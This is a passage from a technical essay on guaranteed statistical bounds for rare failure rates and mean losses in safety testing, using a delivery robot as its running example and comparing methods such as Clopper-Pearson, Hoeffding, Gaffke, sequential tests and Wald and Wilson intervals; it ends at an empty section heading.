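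Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, prove this by mixing a rare, enormous value into an ordinary distribution. With numbers for the delivery robot, the proof runs as follows. Under distribution A, the robot causes an average of €2 of damage per trip. Distribution B is the same, except that one trip in a million causes a loss of €1 billion. The mean under B is

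0.999999 × €2 + 0.000001 × €1,000,000,000 ≈ €1,002

The rare event raises the mean by €1,000, but a test of 10,000 trips misses it with probability (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99%. A test that misses it cannot be distinguished from a test under A.

Suppose a recipe gives a correct upper bound in at least 95% of campaigns under every distribution. Under B, the bound must be at least €1,002 in 95% of campaigns. Only 1% of campaigns under B contain the billion-euro trip, so the recipe must also give at least €1,002 in 94% or more of campaigns under A, where the true mean is €2. A one-in-a-billion trip that costs 10¹⁵ euros adds €1 million to the mean and is absent from 99.999% of campaigns, so the bound under A must be at least €1 million in nearly 95% of campaigns. The trip can be made rarer and costlier without limit, so a recipe that keeps its guarantee must give an infinite bound in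 at least 95% of campaigns, which makes it useless.

An admission test has the same limitation. Suppose the city wants at most a 5% chance of admitting any robot whose average damage exceeds its budget. For any harmless robot, there is an over-budget robot that behaves identically except in an event so rare that the test will almost certainly miss it, so the harmless robot can also have at most a 5% chance of admission. The city would do as well by admitting 5% of robots at random, without testing them. Zhu and Duchi (2026) state the general result in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*. If we know only that the mean is finite, a test with error probability α has at most an α chance of detecting any alternative.

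Damage cannot be negative, so the theorem's condition that every real number is a possible mean does not hold here. Zhu and Duchi use this lower limit of zero to construct valid lower confidence bounds, which could show that the average damage exceeds a budget. But the city needs an upper bound, to show that the average damage stays within the budget. The lower limit does not help with that, because the proof above only adds large losses and so still applies when no loss is negative.

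Failure rates do not have this problem because each failure counts as 1, however bad it is. An unseen event with a probability of one in a million can raise the failure rate by at most one in a million.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

The most common remedy is a known range of possible values. If no trip can cost more than €1 million, an event with a probability of one in a million adds at most €1 to the mean. Romano and Wolf, Jain and colleagues, and Angelopoulos and colleagues rely on such a range to guarantee their intervals.

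Even when the possible damage has a known limit, a high limit leaves a large margin of error. An accident with a probability of just under 0.03% per trip has a 5% chance of never occurring in 10,000 trips. If it costs €1 million, it adds about €300 per trip to the average damage. Any upper bound on that average with 95% guaranteed coverage must therefore be at least about €300 per trip, even after a test with no damage. The maker could lower the bound by recording only insured payouts, capped at, say, €10,000, but the bound would then apply only to the average payout, and someone else would bear the rest of the damage.

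A known limit on the higher moments can be used instead of a known range. Moments are averages of powers of the loss, so they give extra weight to extreme values. The limit must be a specific number, because the impossibility persists even if every distribution in the class has finite moments of all orders, as Romano and Wolf point out. The billion-euro event raises the standard deviation of the loss to about €1 million, so a maker who knew that the standard deviation was at most €1,000 could rule out that event.

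Jain and colleagues mention another possible assumption, a known upper limit on the kurtosis. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and, if the ordinary losses under A are small, about a million for distribution B. Assuming a limit is awkward for a very safe machine, because it implies a minimum accident rate. If each trip has a small probability p of an accident and every accident causes the same loss, the kurtosis is close to 1/p. Assuming a kurtosis of at most 1,000 therefore means assuming that the robot has an accident at least once in about 1,000 trips.

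Any limit on the variance or the largest possible loss must come from outside the sample, because a rare event that changes the mean without appearing in the sample also changes both of them. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) lists both among the quantities that a sample cannot control under the theorem's conditions. A pavement robot's weight and speed may justify a limit on the damage from a collision, but they are less helpful for limiting the harm if the robot blocks an ambulance or starts a fire.

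The city can also estimate the share of trips that cause more than €1,000 of damage. This share is a failure rate, so the city can bound it without knowing the range of possible damage. He and colleagues mention value-at-risk, the level of loss that a trip exceeds with no more than a chosen small probability. The same formula as before gives a guaranteed bound for this too. With 95% confidence, at most 0.03% of trips cause more damage than the worst of 10,000 tested trips, but the test doesn't limit how much more they cause.

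### Accepting a small probability of error

Many engineers would say that a guaranteed bound is unnecessary. Bensalem et al. distinguish a "binary" view of safety, which looks for a definite boundary within which a system is safe, from a "probabilistic" view. They favour the probabilistic view for complex AI systems and think the binary view may suit mainly simple, predictable machines. He et al., who share the probabilistic view, cite a survey in which half of the respondents would accept self-driving cars with a crash rate below 5 in 10 million "per population".

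For failure rates, this is a good answer to the (1 − p)ⁿ argument. The chance that a robot with a 1% failure rate passes 10,000 scenarios without a failure is negligible compared with every other risk in the safety case. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% also takes only about 2.3 times as many failure-free scenarios, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls exponentially with n.

But after setting a tolerable failure rate, the maker still has to choose a confidence level. A 5% chance of error may be acceptable for one decision but too high for a long series. If the maker verifies the robot again after each of 50 software updates, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one wrong bound is 92%. Using 99.9% confidence for each update keeps that chance below 5%.

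Anyone who accepts a stated error probability also assumes that it is correct. For the robot that fails once in a million trips, the normal bound has a stated error probability of 5% but an actual one of 99%. A guarantee need not make the interval much wider. For quantities between 0 and 1, Romano and Wolf constructed an interval that has guaranteed coverage and, in the limit of large samples, is no wider than the normal one. No such interval exists for unlimited losses, even if we accept a small probability of error, because without an assumption about the losses, no finite bound can be guaranteed to keep that probability small.

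## Upper bounds that hold at their stated confidence

If outcomes are i.i.d., an upper bound on the failure rate can have guaranteed coverage. The number of failures in n scenarios then follows a binomial distribution, in which the failure rate p is the only unknown. A tester can therefore calculate the exact probability of any test result for any candidate value of p, whether n is 20 or 10 million. The tester rules out every value of p that would make so few failures too improbable, and the highest remaining value is the upper bound.

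### Tests without failures

Suppose the delivery robot completes all n scenarios safely. A robot with failure rate q would do so with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls as q rises. The maker rules out every q for which this probability is below δ. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − q)ⁿ = δ, so the upper bound is

U = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true rate is above U, the probability of a clean record is below δ. With δ = 0.05, the maker would therefore wrongly report this bound in fewer than 5% of campaigns.

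For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, which gives the shortcut U ≈ ln(1/δ)/n. The bound is about 3/n at 95% confidence, since ln 20 is 2.996, about 4.6/n at 99%, and about 6.9/n at 99.9%. Using 3/n is safe because it is always slightly above the exact bound. For 20 clean runs it gives 15% instead of 13.9%. For 10,000 clean runs both formulas give 0.030%, or about 1 failure in 3,300 trips, well within the city's limit of 1 in 1,000.

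To plan a test, the maker can solve for n instead. Showing that the failure rate is at most θ takes ln δ/ln(1 − θ) failure-free scenarios, or about 3/θ at 95% confidence:

| Threshold θ | Failure-free scenarios needed | Computing time at one second per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 minutes |
| 5 in 10 million | 6 million | 69 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

The lower two thresholds are the figures He and colleagues cite for publicly acceptable crash rates and for aircraft. Neither is a rate per scenario, so anyone using them in a safety argument would have to convert them first.

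A robot that only just meets the threshold will probably not pass such a test. A robot whose true failure rate is half the threshold has a 22% chance of completing the required number of scenarios without a failure. At a tenth of the threshold, the chance is 74%.

### Tests with failures

The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures k. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, write it as

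U = the largest q for which P(at most k failures in n scenarios, given rate q) ≥ δ

When k = 0, this probability is (1 − q)ⁿ, so U equals the zero-failure bound. In general, U is the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which standard statistics software can compute.

To see why the coverage is guaranteed, fix the true rate p. The bound falls below p only if the count is so low that the probability of that many failures or fewer is under δ. Let k* be the highest such count. The bound is wrong exactly when the test produces k* failures or fewer, and by the choice of k* this happens with a probability below δ. (If no count is that improbable, the bound is never wrong.)

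For 10,000 scenarios and one-sided 95% confidence, the results are as follows. The last column contains the simpler Hoeffding bound, explained below.

| Failures | Observed share | Clopper-Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% | 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.047% | 1.23% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.092% | 1.26% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.105% | 1.27% |
| 400 | 4% | 4.34% | 5.22% |

The city can therefore admit the robot if it fails at most four times. A robot with a true failure rate of 0.04% passes this test 63% of the time. A robot exactly at the limit of 0.1% passes 2.9% of the time. This is below the permitted 5% because the number of failures is a whole number, and allowing a fifth failure would raise the chance to 6.7%.

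The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound is most conservative for very safe robots. The lowest bound this test can give is 0.030%, so the bound always holds for a robot that fails less often than that. For the robot that fails once in a million trips, the coverage is 100%, compared with 1% for the normal bound. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager note that no other method can improve on the Clopper-Pearson bound unless it adds randomness of its own.

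### The worst of N trips

Robotics papers often contain the zero-failure bound in a different form, as a statement about the worst result in a sample. Suppose the maker records the damage on each of N trips. Let v be the value-at-risk, here the smallest amount that no more than a share ε of all trips exceed. A single trip causes less damage than v with probability at most 1 − ε. The worst of the N trips can be below v only if all of them are, which has probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. So, with confidence of at least

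1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ

the worst tested trip is no lower than v, and at most a share ε of all trips cause more damage than it did.

If damage of v or more counts as a failure, a robot with failure rate ε has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ of completing N runs without one. Setting this probability equal to δ gives ε = 1 − δ^(1/N), the zero-failure bound again. Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) solve the same equation for N in *A Formal Characterization of Black-Box System Safety Performance with Scenario Sampling*. A tester draws starting states for a robot and its surroundings at random and chooses a permitted error probability β. If ln β/ln(1 − ε) runs end without a collision, the tester can call the robot "almost safe" in the region tested, meaning that exceptions make up at most a fraction ε of it.

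Vincent, Feldman and Schwager give a version that works for a trip of any rank, not only the worst, using the same binomial calculation as Clopper-Pearson. After testing 10,000 trips, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1 trip in 1,000 causes more damage than the fifth-worst trip tested. This is the value-at-risk counterpart of passing the city's test with four failures.

### Hoeffding's inequality

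Okamoto proved a simpler bound for counts of failures in 1959, and Hoeffding extended it to any independent scores with a known range. For scores between 0 and 1, the probability that the observed average is too low by ε or more satisfies

P(p − k/n ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the margin ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.22 percentage points.

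This margin is the same whether the robot fails in half its scenarios or in none. It has to be wide enough for a failure rate of 50%, where outcomes vary most, so it's far too wide when failures are rare. To meet the city's limit after a test with no failures, the maker would need about 1.5 million scenarios with Hoeffding's bound, compared with 2,995 with the exact one. For a threshold of one in a billion, it would need 1.5 × 10¹⁸ scenarios with Hoeffding's bound, compared with 3 billion with the exact one.

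The difference is smaller for common failures. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, calculate how many simulations are needed to estimate a probability to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence. Okamoto's bound requires 18,445, and Clopper-Pearson at most 9,701. They advise against using Okamoto's bound for probabilities. Hoeffding's inequality has the advantage that independent outcomes need not be identically distributed, so it still bounds the average failure probability when that probability varies from run to run.

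### Scores between 0 and 1

Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply if the city asks about the average insured payout per trip. If payouts are capped at €10,000, dividing each one by the cap gives a score between 0 and 1. The table shows 95% upper bounds on the average payout for two possible tests of 10,000 trips. In one there were no payouts, and in the other 100 trips led to a payout of €1,000 each, an average of €10 per trip.

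| Method | No payouts | 100 payouts of €1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | €122 | €132 |
| Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz | €122 | €132 |
| Empirical Bernstein | €8.60 | €21.30 |
| Betting, with the best fixed stake | €3.00 | €13.50 |
| Gaffke | €3.00 | €13.50 |

By the same reasoning as for the €1 million accident, no guaranteed bound can be much below €3 after a test without payouts.

Empirical Bernstein bounds use the observed variance s² to narrow the margin. One version that Jain and colleagues describe becomes, for a one-sided bound,

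average + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The middle term is small when the scores vary little. The last term covers the risk that the sample variance underestimates the true variance, and it shrinks with 1/n instead of 1/√n. In small samples the last term is the largest and makes the bound very wide.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality applies to the whole distribution of scores. In the example, with 95% confidence, the true share of trips above any given payout is at most 1.22 percentage points higher than the observed share, for all payouts at once. To get an upper bound on the average, the tester replaces the lowest 1.22% of payouts with the €10,000 cap. If those payouts were all zero, the result is the same as Hoeffding's, so the method doesn't help much with a robot that rarely causes damage. It is more useful when most scores are well above the minimum. Budde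 and colleagues prove that the DKW interval is never wider than Hoeffding's and can be half as wide.

Betting methods start from a candidate average m. An imaginary bettor starts with €1 and bets before each trip that the score Y will be below m. Each trip multiplies the bettor's money by 1 + λ(m − Y), where λ sets the stake. If the true average is m or higher, the bettor can't expect a profit, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. So the tester rules out every m at which the bettor reaches €20.

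With the largest possible stake, each trip with score 0 multiplies the bettor's money by 1/(1 − m). After n such trips the bettor has (1 − m)⁻ⁿ euros, which reaches 1/δ when m = 1 − δ^(1/n). This is again the zero-failure bound. But at this stake a single trip with the maximum payout would leave the bettor with nothing, so the stake is usually smaller in practice.

In 2005, Gaffke proposed a different way to calculate an upper bound. The tester adds one imaginary trip with the maximum score to the n real ones, then averages all n + 1 scores using random weights. The weights are the lengths of the pieces when a stick of length 1 is cut at n random points. The tester repeats this with many random cuts, and the 95th percentile of the averages is the upper bound. After a clean test, each average equals the weight of the imaginary trip. That weight exceeds u with probability (1 − u)ⁿ, so the result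 is again the zero-failure bound. Whenever all scores are 0 or 1, Gaffke's bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound.

For two decades, nobody could prove that the method was valid for all scores between 0 and 1. Vlassis and Thomas proved Gaffke's conjecture in July 2026, in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. The underlying test's stated error probability holds at every sample size, for any independent non-negative quantities whose expected values satisfy the hypothesis being tested.

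The guarantee adds little to the interval's width. In *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*, Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) prove that Gaffke's interval becomes as narrow as the normal one in large samples. They also prove that it is never wider than the interval from the best fixed bet, even if the tester chooses that bet after seeing the data. Gaffke's interval isn't quite optimal, since they construct a valid interval that is slightly shorter for some samples, but they don't expect the improvement to matter in typical applications.

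*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared the methods on small samples of scores that could be 0, ½ or 1. It calculated the coverage of two-sided 95% intervals for 3,321 distributions by listing every possible outcome. With 30 observations, the lowest coverage of Gaffke's interval was 95.4%. Its average width was 0.268, compared with 0.323 for betting, 0.426 for a method based on DKW, 0.470 for Hoeffding and 0.847 for empirical Bernstein. Abraham's software computes Gaffke's interval in under a millisecond for any sample size.

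*On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) points out that if trips have different expected scores, Gaffke's lower bound applies to the largest expected score, not the average. By symmetry, Gaffke's upper bound is then guaranteed only for the smallest expected score, which is of little use for safety. Hoeffding's bound would still cover the average.

### Uses on robots, controllers and language models

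In 2024, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager tested guaranteed bounds on three standard robot models from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, Half Cheetah and Swimmer). For each measure of performance, they ran a fixed policy 10,000 times to approximate the true value, then computed the bound 1,000 times, each time from 100 new runs. They permitted an error of 20%, so the theory requires at least 80% of the bounds to be above the true value, and this held in every case. This confirms the mathematics when its assumptions hold, since the same simulator supplied both the test runs and the true value. At 80% confidence, 100 runs without a failure would only limit the failure rate to 1.6%.

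*CORE-RL* applied Clopper-Pearson to learned controllers that the tester can query but not inspect. It trained 12 controllers, using four training methods on each of three simulated tasks, and ran each controller 10,000 times. A run counted as a failure if the controller did not complete the task or exceeded a safety budget. To pass, a controller needed an upper bound on its failure rate of no more than 5%, at 90% confidence for all the tests together. A Bonferroni correction divided the permitted error probability among the tests, which made each individual bound stricter.

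Only two of the 12 controllers passed. Another, which steered a simulated car, failed in 4.60% of its runs but did not pass because its upper bound was 5.10%, above the 5% limit. At an uncorrected 90% confidence, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the controller would have passed. One of the two that passed failed in 2.9% of its runs, but in 68% after the testers added random noise to both its sensors and its actions.

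The same experiments show how weak Hoeffding's inequality can be when the range of possible rewards is wide. One controller earned an average reward of 26.45 over 10,000 runs, but the guaranteed lower bound on its expected reward was −273.54. The distance between the average and the bound is proportional to the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards, even if no run comes near either.

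*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applies Clopper-Pearson to the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. The i.i.d. assumption holds because the model generates each answer from the same prompt with fresh randomness. The researchers asked two models for the ingredients of an explosive and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed chemicals. They allowed only 1,000 generated tokens (word fragments) per setting. No sampled answer was harmful, yet the upper bounds at two-sided 95% confidence ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%. By the zero-failure formula, those two bounds correspond to samples of about 95 and 11 answers, respectively.

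The researchers also computed lower bounds that are certain. A language model assigns a known probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a complete answer is a product of known numbers. Researchers can search for harmful answers and add up their probabilities, and the total can't exceed the true harm probability. The highest such lower bound was about 6 in 10 million, in a setting where the upper bound was 4.9%. The search shows that the model can produce harmful answers, but the upper bound still depends on the number of samples. A delivery robot's maker can't use this method for real streets, because nobody knows the probabilities there.

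A guarantee for new situations also depends on how many situations the tester sampled. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) combines one bound for the runs within each task with another for the choice of tasks. Its introductory example uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each, at 99% confidence. Even if the policy met its requirement on all 250 tasks, it could still miss the requirement on up to 1.8% of new ones under the zero-failure bound, and more runs per task would not reduce this figure.

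### Stopping when the result looks good

All the fixed-sample bounds above assume that the tester chose n without looking at the results. Suppose the robot's maker recalculates the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trip and stops as soon as it drops below 0.1%. This happens after about 3,000 trips if there have been no failures, 4,700 with one failure, 6,300 with two, 7,800 with three and 9,200 with four. Each of these would be a valid test if the maker had chosen it in advance. But a robot whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing at the earliest point and about a 12% chance of passing within 10,000 trips. If the maker kept testing indefinitely, the robot would be certain to pass eventually, because its observed failure rate would at some point be low enough by chance.

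Starting again after each failure has a similar effect. A robot at the city's limit has a 5% chance of passing one test of 2,995 trips, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten such tests. Ending a zero-failure test at the first failure is harmless, as long as the maker accepts the result, because the robot can no longer pass.

Running a test until a two-sided interval is narrow enough also breaks the guarantee. Budde and colleagues explain that a Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed share of failures is close to 0 or 1, so a test with unusually few failures stops early, before later runs can correct the estimate. They calculated that, for 90% intervals with a margin of 5 percentage points either way, the procedure's coverage was below 90% at some failure rates. One widely used verification tool, UPPAAL SMC, applied the procedure by default.

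A tester can make an upper bound hold at its stated confidence in several ways. One is to calculate in advance a number of runs that is enough whatever the failure rate. Another is a two-step test, which uses part of the permitted error probability for a rough estimate of the failure rate, then uses that estimate to set the number of remaining runs. Frey's method allows a check after every run but uses a stricter confidence level for each check, so that the overall error probability stays within its limit. Finding the right level is already very hard for tests of 100 to 1,000 runs.

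Betting methods let testers stop at any time, because Ville's inequality holds at every point in the test simultaneously. Jain and colleagues call the resulting series of intervals a confidence sequence. Gaffke's method does not allow stopping at any time. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) describes it as a fixed-time method whose proof "is not an optional-stopping argument".

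Budde and colleagues recommend the sequential probability ratio test for comparing a probability with a threshold. Suppose the city's limit on the robot's failure rate is 0.1%, and the maker hopes the true rate is 0.02%. The maker keeps a score that starts at 1. After each trip, the maker multiplies the score by the probability of the outcome at a 0.02% failure rate divided by its probability at 0.1%. A safe trip raises the score by 0.08%, and a failure cuts it to a fifth. The robot passes when the score reaches 20. If its true failure rate is 0.1% or higher, its chance of passing is at most 5%, however long the test lasts.

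Under this rule, the robot passes after about 3,740 trips without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,010 trips. With four failures it needs about 11,800 trips, compared with 9,200 in a test of fixed length. If the robot's true failure rate is 0.02%, it passes after about 6,300 trips on average. The maker has to choose the hoped-for rate before the test. A poor choice makes the test longer but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

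## How wrong the normal approximation can be, and when it is good enough

Testers who report a margin of error rarely use a guaranteed bound. Bowyer and colleagues observe that the margins in language model evaluations usually come from the central limit theorem. The resulting normal formula is short and works for almost any average. It gives nearly the same result as the exact calculation when there are enough failures, but it can make a robot look much safer than it is when there are few.

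### The Wald bound

The textbook upper bound, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed share:

U = k/n + z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n)

The multiplier z comes from the normal curve. For a one-sided bound it is 1.645 at 95% confidence and 3.09 at 99.9%. With 10,000 scenarios and 95% confidence, the Wald and Clopper-Pearson bounds compare as follows:

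| Failures | Wald bound | Clopper-Pearson bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.026% | 0.047% |
| 4 | 0.073% | 0.092% |
| 5 | 0.087% | 0.105% |
| 400 | 4.32% | 4.34% |

The choice of formula hardly matters when there are 400 failures. With 4 failures, the Wald bound is about a fifth too low, and with no failures it is zero.

At the city's limit of 0.1%, the two methods differ by one failure. The Wald bound allows five failures instead of four, so a robot exactly at the limit has a 6.7% chance of admission, modestly above the permitted 5%. But if the city tightened its limit to 1 in 10,000 and the maker still ran 10,000 scenarios, the Wald bound would admit any robot with no failures, and a robot exactly at that limit would have no failures 37% of the time.

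The same calculation gives the bound's coverage. At a true failure rate of 0.01%, the Wald bound is zero in the 37% of campaigns without a failure, and therefore wrong. A single failure raises it to 0.026%, which is high enough. So a bound with a nominal confidence of 95% is right in only about 63% of campaigns. The coverage improves as failures become more common:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 scenarios | Actual coverage of the 95% Wald bound |
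|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 63.2% |
| 0.04% | 4 | 90.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 93.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 94.3% |
| 4% | 400 | 94.7% |

The improvement is not steady, and coverage falls from 92.6% at 2.6 expected failures to 75.1% at 2.7. This happens because a test with exactly one failure gives a bound of 0.0264%, which covers a true rate of 0.026% but not one of 0.027%. The number of failures is a whole number, so the bound can take only certain values, and coverage drops each time the true rate passes one of them. A tester who doesn't know the robot's true rate can't tell which side of a drop it is on.

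### The Berry-Esseen theorem

The Berry-Esseen theorem, from the early 1940s, limits how far the distribution of an average can be from the normal curve at any given sample size. Take n i.i.d. quantities with standard deviation σ, and let β be the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by σ³. For every threshold x, the probability that the average lies less than x standard errors above its mean differs from the normal value Φ(x) by at most

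Cβ/√n

where C is a constant that does not depend on the distribution.

For outcomes scored 0 or 1, β is easy to calculate. Write q for 1 − p. A failure has probability p and lies a distance q from the mean, and a safe run has probability q and lies a distance p from it. The average cubed distance is therefore pq³ + qp³ = pq(p² + q²). Dividing by σ³ = (pq)^(3/2) gives β = (p² + q²)/√(pq), so the error in any probability is at most

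0.4097 (p² + q²)/√(npq)

When failures are rare, q and p² + q² are both close to 1, and the limit simplifies to about 0.41/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. If 4 failures are expected, the normal approximation is no better with a million scenarios than with 10,000.

| Expected failures | Scenarios at a failure rate of 0.04% | Berry-Esseen limit on the error | Actual largest error |
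|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | 20.5 percentage points | 12.9 points |
| 100 | 250,000 | 4.1 points | 2.7 points |
| 1,700 | 4.25 million | 1.0 point | 0.6 points |

In the top row, the largest error occurs at the threshold of four failures. The robot has a 62.9% chance of at most four failures, but the normal curve gives 50%. Most of that gap comes from comparing a whole-number count with a smooth curve. Evaluating the curve at 4.5 instead of 4, which is called a continuity correction, reduces the largest error to about 3 percentage points.

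Esseen showed in 1956 that no constant smaller than 0.4097 can work for every distribution, and the distribution that proves this has only two possible values, like a failure record. J. Schulz proved in 2016 that 0.4097 is enough for outcomes scored 0 or 1. Zolotukhin, Nagaev and Chebotarev (2018), in *On a bound of the absolute constant in the Berry–Esseen inequality*, used a supercomputer to check such outcomes at every sample size up to 500,000, and proved a slightly larger constant, 0.409954, for all sizes. They also cite a smaller constant, 0.3607, for tests with at least 200 scenarios and between about 0.26 and 6 expected failures, but with 4 expected failures it only lowers the limit to 18 percentage points.

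For other distributions, the best constant proven for every sample size is 0.469, so guaranteeing a given accuracy takes 31% more observations than it would with 0.4097. *The Berry-Esseen Constant Conjecture is Eventually True* (He and Cheng, September 2026) proves that 0.4097 is valid for every distribution with a finite third moment once the sample is large enough. The proof covers samples of at least about 2e^(10¹⁷) observations, a number with some 43 quadrillion digits, though He and Cheng did not try to minimise this threshold. Whether the constant holds for all smaller samples is still unknown. The answer would not affect tests that count failures, because Schulz's proof already covers them at every sample size.

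The theorem has two limitations as a guide to the Wald bound. It assumes the true standard error is known, so it leaves out the additional error from estimating σ with the same sample. It also limits the error at the worst threshold, which for rare failures lies near the centre of the distribution, while a safety bound depends on the tail. The absolute error is usually smaller in the tail, but so is the probability that the tester wants to know. An error of 1 percentage point raises a stated 5% chance of a wrong bound to at most 6%, but it could raise a stated 0.1% chance to 1.1%. Reducing the theorem's limit to 0.1 percentage points takes about 168,000 expected failures.

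Some versions of the theorem have a limit that shrinks as the threshold moves further from the mean. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (Hickernell, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) uses one whose limit falls with the cube of that distance but has a large constant, 18.1. This limit is tighter than the uniform one only beyond roughly 3.3 to 3.8 standard errors, which is further out than even a 99.9% bound needs.

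### Coverage averaged over many failure rates

Coverage in a simulation depends heavily on the failure rates the experimenters choose. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates evenly from 0 to 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 independent tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 tests. They repeated this five times with fresh random numbers. For every test, they used several methods to calculate intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate.

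With 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true value in 92.5% of tests. If the estimate were exactly normal, a multiplier of 1.78 would give that coverage, rather than the 1.96 that the testers used. Coverage was lower in smaller tests. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results and measures how much the average varies, also fell short of 95%. It doesn't help when every observed result is zero, because every resample is then all zeros too and the interval has no width.

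Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation gave some absurd intervals on a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, where some intervals shrank to a single point and others extended beyond 100%.

For a safe robot, the figure of 92.5% is too optimistic because it averages over success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only about 2% of those lie within one percentage point of either end. If a robot fails in 1% of runs, 37% of tests with 100 runs contain no failures, and the normal interval's coverage is again about 63%. The paper's title advises against using the central limit theorem with fewer than "a few hundred" datapoints, a phrase Bowyer and colleagues say they kept loose to avoid suggesting a fixed cutoff. They were right to avoid one, because the delivery robot's 10,000 scenarios are far more than a few hundred, yet with one expected failure the Wald bound performs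 no better than it does with one expected failure in 100 runs.

### The Wilson interval

A small change to the Wald bound removes its worst faults. In 1927 Edwin Wilson proposed calculating the standard error from the candidate failure rate instead of the observed share. The upper bound is then the rate U at which the observed share lies exactly z standard errors too low:

U − k/n = z√(U(1 − U)/n)

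Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in U, with the solution

U = [k/n + z²/(2n) + z√((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

When a test has no failures, this bound reduces to z²/(n + z²), or about 2.7/n at 95% confidence, which is close to the exact 3/n. For the delivery robot's 10,000 scenarios, the bound is 0.027% with no failures, 0.089% with four and 0.103% with five. The city would therefore make the same decision as with Clopper-Pearson.

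*LLMs as MDP Designers* (Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates with 95% Wilson intervals for a system that uses language models to set up robot training, mostly from 10 runs per task. For a task with 10 successes in 10 runs, the Wilson interval extends down to 72% and the Clopper-Pearson interval to 69%. The Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%.

Experts disagree about whether the Wilson interval is good enough. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Both came close to their nominal coverage even in small tests, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Budde and colleagues classify the Wilson interval as unsound, along with the Wald interval and several other approximations. Jiang and Hickernell (2014), in *Guaranteed Monte Carlo Methods for Bernoulli Random Variables*, similarly write that the Wilson interval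 performs better than the Wald interval but "carries no guarantee".

Bowyer and colleagues measure coverage averaged over true rates. Budde and colleagues instead require the stated coverage at every possible true rate p, and they point out that an average of 95% does not meet the standard definition of a 95% confidence interval.

The two criteria can give very different figures for the same method. Suppose the robot fails slightly less than once in 57,000 trips. About 16% of tests with 10,000 trips then contain at least one failure. Even one failure puts the lower end of the two-sided 95% Wilson interval just above the true rate, so the interval from each of these tests excludes the true rate. Coverage at this failure rate is therefore about 84%, even though the average over all rates is close to 95%.

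For a safety claim, though, that error is harmless, because the interval makes the robot look worse than it is. The one-sided Wilson upper bound has better coverage. For a robot that rarely fails, its coverage is lowest when the true failure rate is just above 0.027%. At that rate, 6.7% of tests show no failures, and those tests give a bound slightly below the true rate. So when failures are rare, a Wilson upper bound with 95% nominal confidence covers the true rate at least about 93.3% of the time, whereas the coverage of the Wald bound can approach zero.

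The worst case is still the better criterion for certifying one machine. Averaging makes sense for a benchmark that ranks many models of widely varying ability, since intervals that are too narrow for some models are too wide for others. A robot has one failure rate, and if the method performs badly at that rate, it will perform badly in every campaign. Bowyer and colleagues did test their recommendations on models that mostly succeed or mostly fail. The Bayesian intervals generally had coverage at least as high as the normal ones, which is reassuring but not a guarantee.

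Developers of verification software have often used methods that fail the stricter criterion. Budde and colleagues surveyed statistical model checkers, programs that estimate probabilities in a model of a system by simulating it many times. When the user fixed the number of runs, five of eight tools used a sound method by default, though three of the five used the inefficient Okamoto bound. When the user fixed the desired margin and the tool set the number of runs, only two of ten were sound. One version of the researchers' own tool, MODES, used a Wilson interval with a continuity correction by default, which still falls slightly short of its stated coverage at high confidence and extreme failure rates. A later version uses Clopper-Pearson.

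### Widening the normal interval to guarantee its coverage

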